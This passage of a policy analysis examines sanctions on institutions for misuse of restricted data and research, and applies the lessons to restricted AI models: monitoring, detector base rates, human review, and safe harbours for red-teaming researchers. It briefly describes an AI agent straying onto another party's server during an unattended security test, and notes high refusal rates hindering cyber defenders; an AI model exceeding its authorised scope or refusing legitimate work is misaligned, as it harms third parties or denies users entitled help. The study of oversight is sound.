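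### How health databases bind institutions

Controlled health data is closer to a restricted model in other ways, since a researcher uses it on a computer and can copy what it produces. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, a database that links people's genes to their health. A principal investigator requests particular data for a particular project, and an official with authority to sign for the university must also sign the request. This avoids the problem of a professor accepting OpenAI's terms without the power to bind the university.

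The university and the scientist both agree to keep the data secure, not to try to identify anybody, and to tell the NIH about a breach within 24 hours. The NIH can suspend or end their access if they break the terms. Violations can be fairly mild. In 2009, a group at Yale retracted a paper on the genetics of addiction because it had come out before an embargo on the dbGaP data ended. The retraction penalized the authors rather than Yale.

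UK Biobank, a British charity, also contracts with the institution. Its Material Transfer Agreement normally runs for three years, and the institution can't negotiate the terms. The published version (UK Biobank, 2022) bars the institution from sharing or selling the data. If the institution breaks this rule, the charity can terminate the agreement immediately and demand the data back. Each institution must also report every year on whether the people with access are the people it registered. If it doesn't report, the charity suspends its access.

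Until 2024, approved researchers could download most of the data to their own computers. The charity then moved nearly everyone to an online platform and blocked downloads of the original files. Researchers could still download their results, because journals require them for publication, but the platform had no system for checking whether a results file contained the volunteers' records.

### The sale of UK Biobank data in 2026

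On 14 April 2026, a researcher who was presumably in China and asked to stay anonymous emailed the charity to warn that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers and found three that seemed to offer volunteers' records, at least one covering all 500,000 people. The data did not include names or addresses. Alibaba took the listings down, and nobody appears to have bought anything from them.

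In June, UK Biobank (2026) published its oversight committee's report on the investigation. The committee believes that in each case someone altered the data so that it could be exported from the platform as results.

| Hospital | What the charity learned | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya | An unregistered postgraduate used a colleague's login | Banned |
| Tongji | An unregistered temporary employee used a researcher's account | Banned |
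| Beijing Chao-Yang and its partner, China-Japan Union | A listing showed identifiers from their project, with no clear explanation | Both banned, but the charity may reconsider |
| Shanghai Ninth People's | A dataset from a seller matched its project | Under investigation, no ban reported |

The charity had written to three institutions by 17 April. On 23 April, nine days after the email, Murray (2026) told MPs in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* that the charity had revoked the access of the institutions it had identified.

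The hospitals also acted fairly quickly, and within seven weeks two of them had each identified the person responsible. Second Xiangya made that person delete the data, and Tongji inspected the storage devices its employee had used. A provider hopes for roughly this response when it holds an institution accountable, because nobody in Britain could have searched those devices.

But the committee warned that its account relied heavily on what the hospitals said, and that the charity had little chance to verify it. medConfidential, a British privacy campaign, wrote in *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again* that the review was neither comprehensive nor forensic. The hospitals' explanations may well be true, since people do lend each other logins, but a hospital that wants its access back has a reason to blame a temporary employee rather than one of its registered scientists.

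The bans on Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union are harder to defend. Their principal investigator showed the charity a dataset from the seller, and the charity's analysts traced it to the Shanghai hospital's project. But the screenshot in the listing contained identifiers that the charity had given to the Beijing project, so the suspicion was reasonable. A temporary suspension would make sense, and the bans may amount to that, since the charity may still lift them.

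The charity also had to decide how much of an institution to ban. Second Xiangya is part of Central South University, which runs its own UK Biobank projects. The charity asked the university to make sure the hospital did what it had been told, rather than banning the whole university. This seems a sensible compromise because it gives someone senior a reason to intervene without cutting off people in other departments who had nothing to do with the sale.

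Everyone else lost access anyway when the charity closed the platform on 23 April at the British government's request. It emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them, and expected to reopen in early May. In autumn it was still waiting for final approval, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. A staged reopening was under way by December, when the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited local researchers to hear about it.

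The closure wasn't meant as a punishment, but it affected researchers in much the same way. They complained of missed deadlines and analyses that stopped halfway. The charity covered some of their costs and extended all projects by six months. If someone found a way to get weapons designs out of a restricted biology model, its provider might similarly have to close the model to every institution until it had a fix.

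### Using access to make institutions clean up

The reopening let the charity use access as a reward. The old system had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data. About 700 of them had failed to confirm that they had deleted it when their agreements ended, although their contracts required them to confirm this and the charity had sent reminders.

In the summer, UK Biobank's chief executive announced in *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) that only researchers who had completed their training, submitted their annual reports and deleted data from finished projects would regain access. The conditions applied to institutions as well as projects, so the date each researcher regained access depended partly on whether their institution complied (UK Biobank, *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*). One researcher's failure to delete old data could therefore delay colleagues at the same institution, giving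 them a good reason to check that it had been deleted.

Cutting off access seems to have worked reasonably well. By autumn, most researchers had met the deletion requirements, although the charity still barred some who hadn't removed volunteers' data from their private code repositories. This is some of the better evidence that institutions respond to losing access, because hundreds of confirmations were still missing after a contract and some reminders. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers who wanted to return differ from the 700 institutions, some of which may have finished with the data years ago and no longer need access.

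A busy department can also confirm that data has been deleted without checking every laptop. UK Biobank evidently knew this, since it planned in August to pay two outside organisations to report on whether researchers had deleted their data.

An AI provider could copy this method by renewing a university's access each year only after the university had removed former students from its access lists and reviewed how its laboratories used the model. This would probably cause less resentment than a ban after an incident, and the university could avoid losing access by completing both steps on time.

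The UK Biobank case is the closest of the three to model access. The charity gives each project its own set of identifiers for the volunteers, so its analysts could trace even a screenshot to a particular project, but an AI model's answer usually carries no such mark. A provider that has kept its records can search them for the answer, but a researcher who has rewritten a protocol or changed a few lines of an attack program may be much harder to trace.

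### Did misuse become rarer?

Nobody seems to have measured whether the ban deterred misuse in any of the three cases. Misuse at a banned institution falls because people there no longer have access, so the drop doesn't show that the ban deterred anyone. A test of deterrence would need to study researchers elsewhere who heard about the ban and could still have broken the rules.

The cases are also a biased sample, because the threat had already failed in each of them. If a postdoc in Oslo decided not to lend out a login because of what happened to Second Xiangya, there would be no news story about it. So we can't estimate from these three cases how often the threat succeeds.

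UK Biobank provides slightly more evidence. Researchers using its data also leak it by accident, sometimes leaving volunteers' records in the files when they post code online for others to check. UK Biobank reports that this became a growing problem during 2025, although its agreement already let it cut off an institution for sharing data. It has since introduced compulsory training, daily scans and sanctions, and it suspended a major US university because one researcher was careless.

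The increase doesn't show that threats are useless, because journals were encouraging more researchers to post code, and a charity that searches every day will find leaks it would once have missed. Any attempt to judge a sanction by counting incidents would have the same problem. If Texas A&M's fine frightened other universities into reporting every exposure, the official count would rise even as laboratories became safer.

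The charity's policy also gives careless researchers conflicting messages. UK Biobank promises in its guidance to help anyone who reports a mistake at once, and it warns that people who stay silent may lose access. But Collins told researchers that posting volunteers' data is a material breach and that sanctions will follow. A doctoral student who notices such a mistake might be unsure which applies and delete the file without reporting it. The scans search new public code within 24 hours, which gives the student some reason to report the mistake.

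If the hospitals' accounts are right, the people who took the data may not have known that their hospitals could lose access. The postgraduate at Second Xiangya and the temporary employee at Tongji weren't registered, so they presumably hadn't done the training that registered researchers must complete. The colleagues whose logins they used should have known, but the threat of losing access didn't stop them from sharing their passwords or leaving them where someone could find them.

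None of the three institutions found the misuse and reported it promptly. Minnesota's researchers published theirs, a watchdog revealed Texas A&M's exposures, and an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank about the sale of its data. The charity's independent risk expert thought it might never have learned of the sale without that email. The hospitals acted after the sale was discovered, but someone deciding whether to sell the data would have seen little sign that anyone was checking.

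On 25 April, two days after the news broke, UK Biobank received a second anonymous email, about a Chinese training company that might have been using its data without permission. Publicity about a sanction may therefore encourage people to report other misuse, although one email isn't much evidence. Both senders wrote directly to the charity and, as far as anyone knows, not to their own institutions. A provider that wants to hear from a researcher's worried colleagues should probably let them report concerns without going through the university.

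UK Biobank's committee recommended a review of tougher sanctions on researchers, but the bigger change is an "airlock", a system that will check files before they leave the platform. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the end of downloads the most important change, because the old system had relied on trust. The charity estimated that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and it plans to automate most of the work in 2027. For a restricted biology model, the equivalent would be the live blocking that OpenAI left out of GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

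## What happened when researchers were prosecuted or their institutions paid?

Governments can punish research misconduct with fines and prison as well as loss of access. Duke University paid $112.5 million after a technician falsified research data. The University of Tennessee paid nothing, although one of its professors went to prison for sharing restricted military research. A few other universities have broken export rules and received small fines or none.

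### How Duke came to owe $112.5 million

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover money from anyone who obtained it with a false claim. The defendant usually owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each claim. In research, the defendant is normally the university, because it applies for the grant, reports on progress and receives the money. If a laboratory wins a $1 million grant with invented results, the university could owe $3 million plus penalties, even if it spent every dollar on salaries and equipment.

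The university must have made the claim knowingly, but the Act counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, though not ordinary carelessness. A university that deliberately avoids finding out can therefore still be liable, which removes some of the advantage of doing so.

A technician in a Duke airway laboratory produced false data from mouse research. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Duke University Agrees to Pay U.S. $112.5 Million to Settle False Claims*, the government alleged that falsified or fabricated material went into 30 federal grants between 2006 and 2018. Bricker Graydon's *Duke University to pay $112 million in research fraud settlement* notes that Duke had fired the technician in 2013 for embezzling grant funds. The alleged false claims probably continued for another five years because later applications and reports relied on the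 old results.

The lawsuit linked the technician's data to as much as $200 million in grants, according to a New York Times report that Pulse Uganda republished. Duke stood to lose up to three times that amount, or $600 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Duke to pay $113 million in record research fraud case*. It settled for less than a fifth of the $600 million. The university admitted that the technician had falsified data, but the settlement did not resolve whether Duke was liable. No court decided whether the technician's knowledge counted as Duke's.

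The technician, who pleaded guilty to embezzling more than $25,000, could never have repaid the grants. This case illustrates why Arlen and Kraakman don't want the law to rely mainly on punishing individuals.

### The paid whistleblower

Joseph Thomas, a research analyst in Duke's pulmonary division, filed the case in 2014. The Act allows a private person to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The government can take over such a case, but it declined to here, and Thomas pursued it for about five years. He received $33.75 million, 30% of the settlement, the highest share the Act allows.

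Thomas had a strong financial reason to come forward, but a postdoc who tells an AI provider that a colleague is using a borrowed login gets no reward. A reward also helps a whistleblower find lawyers, who may agree to work for years in return for a share of it.

But a large reward may lead an employee to sue rather than tell the dean, who could stop the fraud sooner. The damages also grow as the university receives more grants, so an employee could gain by waiting. The Act reduces the incentive to wait by generally paying only the first person to sue over a particular fraud.

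Thomas could use this law because Duke is private. In 2000, the US Supreme Court decided that private whistleblowers can't use it to sue a state, and courts treat many public universities as part of the state. Private universities are therefore more exposed to these suits, as they are to OpenAI's indemnity.

Feldman and colleagues suggest that US funding agencies could require access controls as a condition of grants. If a university then falsely certified that it was reviewing its access lists, a whistleblower might have a claim. Misusing an AI model wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't by itself cheat the government out of money. The whistleblower would also have to show that the false statement mattered to the government's decision to pay. Any money recovered would go to the government and the whistleblower, not the AI provider.

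The Act lets a court reduce triple damages to double if the defendant reports the fraud within 30 days of learning about it, before any case begins, and cooperates fully. Duke said it discovered possible misconduct in 2013, the year before Thomas sued, but the Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention credit for cooperation. Bloomberg Law reported that this scandal and another at Duke led the NIH to impose extra oversight on how the university managed its research awards.

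### The professor who took his files to China

In Tennessee, a researcher went to prison, but the university was not punished. The Arms Export Control Act requires a licence to share certain military technology with foreigners. Showing restricted data to a foreign student counts as an export even if the student never leaves the United States.

John Roth was an electrical engineer at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasma, an electrically charged gas. Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small company with an Air Force contract to develop a way to steer drones with plasma, subcontracted some of the work to Roth's laboratory. In April 2005, Roth and a university official signed the subcontract, which restricted access to the data, according to training slides that Will Mackie, one of the prosecutors, later made about the case (*Export Control Laws, Technical Data and Academic Research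 Projects*). *Why the Professor Went to Prison* (Golden, 2012) reports that the official who reviewed the subcontract missed the problem this restriction would cause.

Roth wanted a Chinese doctoral student, Xin Dai, on the project. An American student was supposed to handle the restricted data and keep it from Dai, but within months the two were sharing reports. In 2006 Roth proposed replacing Dai with an Iranian student, and the company refused. Roth complained to the university, which is how its export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, learned about the project.

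Witherspoon concluded that the data was restricted and told Roth so by email and phone. Dai left the project. Witherspoon also warned Roth, who was about to lecture in China, not to take anything from the current phase of the work with him. The email in Mackie's slides is dated 11 May 2006. Five days later Roth flew to China with a printed project report, more reports on a flash drive, and a laptop containing a related weapons proposal. While there, he had Dai email him a draft paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's account.

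The university told the FBI, customs and the State Department about its concerns while Roth was away, and federal agents met him at the airport when he returned. In 2008 a jury convicted him on all 17 counts, and the judge later sentenced him to four years. He began serving it in January 2012, after losing his appeals, and left prison in February 2015, according to Kidwell in *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*.

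The company, which had already sought bankruptcy protection, pleaded guilty to ten counts. Its lead scientist, Daniel Sherman, a former student of Roth's, testified against Roth but still received a 14-month sentence.

### Why the university's warning mattered

The Act punishes only wilful violations. The trial judge told the jury that it couldn't convict Roth merely for negligence or a mistake, or if he believed in good faith that his conduct was lawful. Roth had told Witherspoon that his research was in the public domain and therefore exempt. If nobody at the university had corrected him, he could have argued more convincingly that he took the files to China in good faith.

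On appeal, Roth said he had never opened the weapons proposal on his laptop and couldn't have known what was in it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held in *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011) that a conviction required only that he knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew the item was on the government's list of munitions. It found enough evidence that he knew his conduct was unlawful, partly because university officials had warned him that the underlying technology was restricted and told him to take none of the project's data with him.

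The warning was relevant to only part of the case, though. Eight counts concerned data that Dai received while working on the project, apparently before Witherspoon got involved. For those, prosecutors relied on earlier evidence, including that Roth had known since 2004 that the project's type of Air Force funding came with export restrictions.

The university avoided charges because it hadn't known about or condoned Roth's actions and reported them once they were discovered, Mackie told Golden. Prosecutors described the university as a victim that had "cooperated throughout", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison* says that one of Roth's convictions was for defrauding the university of his honest services. In 2010 the Supreme Court limited that offence to bribes and kickbacks, so prosecutors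 would now find it hard to use against a scientist who only broke a university's rules on AI.

The university was also a little lucky. It had signed a contract with clear restrictions, but its export control officer didn't learn about them for a year. The company's former chief executive was surprised that the university "didn't even get its hand slapped". OpenAI's biology terms require proactive oversight throughout, so a similar lapse could put a university in breach even if it later reported the researcher.

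An institution that hosts users of a restricted model could send them dated messages about their particular projects, as Witherspoon did. Such a message makes it much harder for a researcher to claim confusion than a general policy on a website does. It also helps to show that the institution took its duties seriously.

The warning didn't deter Roth, even though it was personal and recent, and the law behind it carried a prison sentence. He seems to have believed that the restrictions were wrong and didn't apply to his work. He may also have thought prosecution was very unlikely, since no professor had gone to prison under this law. This fits Nagin's view that a severe penalty does little to deter people who don't expect to receive it, although one case can't prove a general rule.

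### Export penalties on universities

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods that could have military uses. It can penalise a university without showing that anyone meant to break the law.

The University of Massachusetts Lowell sent an atmospheric testing device, antennae and cables to Pakistan's space agency in 2007. The equipment wasn't on the main list of controlled goods, but the university needed a licence to send the agency anything covered by US export rules. The agency had been on a US list of restricted organisations since 1998 because of its links to nuclear or missile activities. The university might have been allowed to send the same cables to a different laboratory, just as an AI model's answer may be fine for an approved researcher but not for a friend who borrows the login.

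The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2013 *Order Relating to University of Massachusetts at Lowell* set a $100,000 penalty but suspended all of it for two years. If the university committed no further violation in that time, it would owe nothing. The maximum for each violation was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The device was worth $191,870 and the other shipment $12,480, so the maximum total was $633,740.

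It isn't clear whether the university earned this leniency by reporting itself. Burns (2013), in *Cloudy, with a Chance of Fines*, a talk to university research administrators, thought it probably had, but noted that BIS settlement papers no longer included this information. That was a strange choice for an agency that wants universities to come forward, because they need to see that doing so reduces penalties.

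Princeton exported strains of an animal pathogen without licences over five years, discovered the problem during a training session in 2018 and reported itself, according to The Daily Princetonian (2021). It settled 37 alleged violations for $54,000, or about $1,460 each. The order also required two audits and two progress reports, which may have cost more than the fine.

The most recent university case seems to be Indiana University's in 2024. The university had sent fruit flies from its collection to laboratories in 16 countries without the required licences. The flies carried a gene for part of the toxin ricin but posed no danger to the public. The university admitted 42 violations. The maximum fine would have been at least $15.3 million, or $364,992 per violation, but the university paid nothing.

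To settle alleged export control violations, Indiana University had to train its administrators and give two presentations about its mistakes to other institutions. It also received a suspended one-year ban on exporting certain items. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Settles Alleged Export Control Violations with Indiana University* (2024) attributes these terms to the university's self-disclosure and extensive cooperation.

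Princeton and Indiana both reported themselves, but only Princeton paid a fine. One possible reason is that BIS issued a policy in 2022, after Princeton's settlement, on when to use penalties other than fines. The agency may also have considered an animal pathogen more serious than a harmless fly.

| Case | Who found the breach | Who was punished | Did cooperation help the institution? |
|---|---|---|---|
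| Duke, 2019 | A colleague sued; Duke says it found possible misconduct in 2013 | Duke paid $112.5 million | No sign of it |
| Tennessee, 2008 | The university, after Roth complained to it | Roth, Sherman and the company | Yes, it faced no charges |
| UMass Lowell, 2013 | Not public | The university, with a suspended $100,000 penalty | Possibly |
| Princeton, 2021 | The university, during training | The university paid $54,000 | Probably |
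| Indiana, 2024 | The university reported it | The university, with no fine | Yes |

Self-reporting seems to help an institution a lot, especially before anyone else complains. But universities that report themselves may also tend to have committed milder violations, so the table can't show how much of the leniency came from reporting. Duke's case also differs because the government had paid out money and wanted it back, while a shipment of fruit flies cost the government nothing.

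The policy on export violations is fairly close to the leniency for self-reporting that Arlen and Kraakman recommend. But a university that expected nothing worse than a suspended fine like Lowell's would have little financial reason to hire another compliance officer.

### Did anyone behave better afterwards?

Many universities changed their procedures after Roth's conviction. Golden reported that representatives of more than 75 universities attended government presentations about the case. The University of Tennessee improved its contract review and export training, and the University of Arizona began requiring people on restricted projects to take a course that discusses Roth.

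BIS later described similar changes at universities that had disclosed violations. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024), the universities introduced more rigorous training and better tracking, and some created new compliance offices.

But none of these accounts compares violations before and after a penalty, so they show that administrators responded, but not whether researchers broke fewer rules. Counts of reported violations are as poor a guide here as they were for Texas A&M, since Princeton's training session brought old shipments to light and added 37 alleged violations to the official record. The effect of Duke's settlement would also be difficult to measure, because False Claims Act cases against universities rarely involve falsified data, and a fall in fraud might not change the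 number of cases.

Some institutions may respond to the risk by excluding people. A research centre at Notre Dame, where six of eight projects were export-controlled, turned away students from prohibited countries. Its director told Golden that getting approval for them or keeping them on unrestricted work was "just too difficult". Universities that feared losing access to an AI model might treat visitors the same way.

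Export enforcement has since become much harsher. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year puts civil and criminal penalties at about $324 million in calendar year 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. It presents the increase as restoring deterrence, but the size of penalties measures the government's toughness, not exporters' behavior. The administrative cases it lists from November 2024 to September 2025 don't include a university.

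Meanwhile, government training and outreach have slowed, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026). This combination could be bad for universities, whose violations often seem to come from confusion. Self-reporting can still reduce a company's penalty. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) describes an engineering firm that disclosed its violations and paid $1.5 million, when the maximum penalty was over $5 million.

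### A statute, a court and an investigator

The officials in these cases were enforcing a statute, but an AI provider has to rely on its contract to punish misuse. The Arms Export Control Act applied to Roth regardless of what he had signed, and it allowed a court to imprison him. An AI provider can close an account or sue, but it can't fine a university or send anyone to prison, and its contract may not bind the researcher personally. Some misuse, such as hacking a hospital, is also a crime, but using a model for an unapproved, harmless project usually breaches only the contract.

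Roth also had a jury, a high standard of proof and an appeal court that explained its reasons in public. Those protections make a severe penalty easier to accept, and the published decision helped other universities understand the rules. OpenAI's biology terms, by contrast, let the company act at its sole discretion, and nobody else may ever learn why a university lost access. Courts are slow, though. Roth went to prison more than five and a half years after his trip to China, while a provider can cut off a suspected weapon-maker the same day.

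The biggest difference may be in the power to investigate. Customs agents copied the papers in Roth's luggage, and FBI agents with a search warrant seized his laptop and flash drive. The FBI also questioned him repeatedly and gave Dai a hidden recorder for a conversation with him, which produced nothing useful. A provider can search its own records of the prompts sent from an account, but it can't search a professor's luggage or make a labmate testify about who was using the account.

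## Can misuse be detected and proved without punishing the innocent?

Suppose someone uses a university account at eleven at night to ask a restricted biology model how long a flu virus survives in the air. The provider can see the question, the answer, the account and the application for access, which describes a vaccine project. But it can't tell who asked the question, whether that afternoon's lab meeting prompted it, or what anyone did with the answer.

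The university could find out much of this by talking to the research group. But it often can't see what its researchers ask the model, so it may not know that it needs to ask. The provider and the university could each easily get the case wrong alone. The provider might suspend someone for legitimate vaccine research, and the university might vouch for a trusted colleague whose requests it has never read.

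When OpenAI reviews activity on GPT-Rosalind-5.5, it considers the apparent purpose as well as the risk, and it accepts that some legitimate research needs review in context. It can ask the customer for information but doesn't promise to do so before it acts.

### Tracing a request to one person

How far a provider can trace a request depends partly on how the institution has set up its account. An institution that sends all its researchers' requests through one program with one API key can still attach a separate code for each user, which OpenAI calls a safety identifier. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, when suspicious traffic to the company's cyber models crosses a threshold and the institution has supplied identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation.

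The suspension apparently lasts seven days unless OpenAI's support staff lift it sooner. So 40 laboratories could lose a model for a week, even if none of them supervised anyone badly, because a programmer left out the field that lets OpenAI tell users apart.

An identifier still shows only which account was used, not who used it. In the UK Biobank case, a postgraduate at Second Xiangya Hospital reportedly used a colleague's login, so the access records would have pointed to the colleague. The colleague may have broken the rules by sharing a password, but that is a much smaller offence than selling the data.

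Physical security keys make this kind of sharing harder. Since 1 October 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have one, with a sign-in credential that nobody can copy to another device. A postdoc can still lend the key to a labmate or leave a laptop open, but can't text a password to a friend abroad. Organisations go through a separate onboarding process, and for GPT-6 Cyber they must list the internet addresses their requests will come from. Those addresses may show that a request came from the university's network, but not who sent it.

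AI agents can also do things that researchers never asked for. If a researcher leaves an agent running a security test overnight and it strays onto someone else's server, its actions appear in the log under the researcher's account. OpenAI advises customers to check an agent's sensitive actions against the approved scope before the agent takes them, and to keep audit logs. A researcher who ignored that advice may have been careless, but that is different from attacking the server on purpose.

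Some customers, perhaps hospitals with patient records, arrange for the provider not to keep their requests. OpenAI calls this Zero Data Retention, and approval for its cyber programme doesn't automatically include it. OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from these customers, sometimes partway through an answer, presumably because it can't read them later.

Deleting records protects patients and unpublished ideas, but it can also hurt an innocent researcher. If nobody kept the flu question, the researcher can't show that it was part of a series about vaccines. The university could keep its own log, though many academics would dislike an administrator reading their half-formed thoughts. The university could reasonably promise to open the log only after a specific warning, and to let the researcher see whatever it finds.

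### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if misuse is rare. Suppose 100,000 approved researchers use restricted models and 10 of them misuse their access in a year. Suppose also that the detector catches 95% of the guilty and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would then flag about 500 innocent researchers and 9 or 10 guilty ones.

On average, the detector flags 95% of the 10 guilty researchers, or 9.5, and 0.5% of the 99,990 innocent ones, or about 500. A flagged researcher therefore has only a 1.9% chance of being guilty (9.5 ÷ 509.5). About 98% of the flags are wrong, even though the detector flags only one innocent researcher in 200, because there are almost 10,000 innocent researchers for every guilty one.

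These numbers are illustrative, and OpenAI doesn't give an error rate for its monitors. It expects the monitors to affect a small portion of traffic and says they may occasionally flag legitimate security work while it calibrates them.

The same detector would be much more reliable against a common offence. If 1,000 of the 100,000 researchers lent out their logins, it would flag 950 of them and 495 innocent people, so about two-thirds of the people flagged would be guilty. A provider should therefore be most careful with flags for the rarest misuse, such as weapons work, even though it will feel the most pressure to act on them.

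The problem gets worse when a provider judges whole institutions. Suppose the 100,000 researchers are spread evenly over 500 universities. A university with 200 innocent researchers has a 63% chance of at least one false flag in the year (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). If one flag triggered a ban, more than 300 universities would lose access, although at most ten have a guilty researcher.

Waiting for a second flag doesn't protect innocent universities well enough, because about a quarter of them would get two or more. A university with 1,000 researchers would expect five false flags. Feldman and colleagues want to bar institutions that repeatedly vouch for problematic users, but a provider that counted flags would mostly bar large universities. It needs to count confirmed cases instead, and adjust for the number of researchers at each university.

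A researcher who studies dangerous viruses will trigger far more false positives than one who studies yeast. A provider that treated several flags as proof of misuse would lose some of the people who know most about preventing epidemics.

### What human review has to add

A reviewer starts with about 510 flagged people, of whom nine or ten are guilty. If the reviewer confirms 95% of the guilty, the result depends almost entirely on how often the reviewer also confirms a case against someone innocent.

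| Share of flagged innocent people the reviewer wrongly confirms | Guilty people confirmed | Innocent people confirmed | Share of confirmed cases that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 25 | 27% |
| 1% | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 0.5 | 95% |

Even if a reviewer is wrong about only one innocent person in 100, 5 of the 14 people confirmed as guilty would be innocent. That would still meet the usual standard in a civil court, that guilt is more likely than not. To reduce the innocent share of those confirmed as guilty to one in 20, the reviewer could be wrong about only one innocent person in 1,000.

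A reviewer is unlikely to be that accurate by reading the same prompts again. If the software flagged the flu question, a tired employee may well find it suspicious too, so the two will tend to make the same mistakes. The reviewer needs different evidence, such as the grant application, the biosafety approval, or a supervisor who remembers assigning the experiment. Most of this evidence is at the university, so asking the university is the provider's best chance of finding out that it is wrong.

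Expense is a weak reason to skip specialist review. If each case takes a specialist four hours, 510 cases would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year. A real system might produce many more flags, but a provider could still review every case where it is considering a serious penalty.

A brief suspension before the review is easier to justify. Suppose a week without the model costs each innocent researcher $2,000 in lost work. Suspending all 500 would cost $1 million, which is worthwhile if it prevents one $4 million attack on a hospital. The same reasoning doesn't support a two-year ban, because the provider would have plenty of time to check before the ban ended.

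Before punishing the institution, the reviewer also has to establish that it did something wrong, such as leaving a former student on the access list or ignoring a complaint. Proof that a postdoc broke into a hospital's network doesn't establish that the university was at fault.

### The August 2026 lockout

An approved researcher can lose access without anyone suspecting misuse. In August 2026 OpenAI removed some individual users from Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its cybersecurity programme. It said their accounts were affected by a technical issue in its verification process, which it had corrected. "This was our error," it wrote, and apologised. It asked people who received an email about the problem to verify again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

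In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user described losing access after more than a month, with no email or warning. OpenAI's support staff said the issue had affected a limited number of people and recommended reapplying. The user reapplied and got a message saying that either the account was ineligible or OpenAI couldn't verify the user's identity. Support then said it couldn't restore the old result or change the new one. Another user exchanged more than 20 messages with OpenAI's automated support without learning the reason.

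These reports come from the users themselves, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people lost access. Its explanation doesn't make the error entirely clear. The faulty check may have approved people who should have failed, in which case it was reasonable to ask them to verify again. It was still unfair to cut them off without warning and make them bear the risk of the company's mistake.

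OpenAI's help page at the time said people could not retry or appeal verification. A later version lets people try again if the system offers another attempt, but OpenAI still says support staff can't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. In another forum post, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had saved technical records of a failed check asked OpenAI only to confirm that its system had recorded the result correctly. OpenAI could do this without revealing how it judges applicants.

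Another such mistake occurred on 5 June, when OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts, blocking access to ChatGPT and its coding tool for 2.8 hours, according to IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026).

The August removals covered individual accounts, so researchers with access through an organisation seem to have kept it. An organisation may also have an OpenAI account team to call, which is an advantage of institutional access. But if a similar error affected a university's approval, everyone there could lose the model at once.

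### When safety research looks like misuse

Safety researchers are especially likely to look guilty of misuse, because the obvious way to find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon is to ask it to. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) observes that safety researchers who try to exploit a model's weaknesses look the same to a developer as malicious users.

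*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for protecting these researchers. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The paper reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the accounts of an artist who was testing whether its image generator copied existing pictures, without warning or explanation. Replacing suspended accounts without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars.

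Longpre and colleagues argue that such suspensions also discourage researchers who are never suspended. Researchers may choose milder tests, delay their work, or tell only close contacts about the worst flaws. Some preferred to study Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack without risking an account. As a result, fewer outsiders test the closed models that many people use.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. It comes largely from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, who acknowledge that the sample leaves out people who had given up on such work. Harrington and Vermeulen thought that enforcement rates were quite low. Both papers date from 2024 and are mainly about models open to the public. Even a low rate can frighten people if one suspension would stop all their other work. Axios reported in August 2026 that many cyber defenders were also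 running into high refusal rates, so safeguards also hinder legitimate users who are not suspended.

Institutional sanctions could make researchers even more cautious. If a student's test might lead to the whole university losing access, the university may forbid such tests. It gets little benefit when the student finds a flaw in someone else's product, and it would have to explain the loss of access to every other department.

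### The safe-harbour proposals

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues propose two. The legal one would stop companies from suing researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws. The technical one would protect their accounts from suspension, since legal protection is little help to a researcher who can't use the model.

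One way to run the technical safe harbour is to let universities and other trusted bodies choose which researchers get access. Each body would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. Feldman and colleagues later proposed a similar arrangement for biologists, but in the safe harbour the institution vouches for researchers partly to protect them from the provider.

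Researchers could register their plans in advance, including which forbidden topics they intend to test and when. If monitoring software flagged an account, the provider would look for a registration, then check whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, whether the requests matched the plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. The provider could also ask the head of the researcher's department whether the institution stood by the work. A researcher who was suspended anyway could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, within a fixed time such as 30 days.

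Registration would help with the base-rate problem. If it cleared 450 of the 500 innocent people and, by mistake, one guilty person, about one in seven of the remaining flags would be correct, up from one in 54. But it works only if people know what they will test before they start. A biologist who notices dangerous information in a restricted model's output, and asks three more questions to see how bad the problem is, won't have registered those questions in advance.

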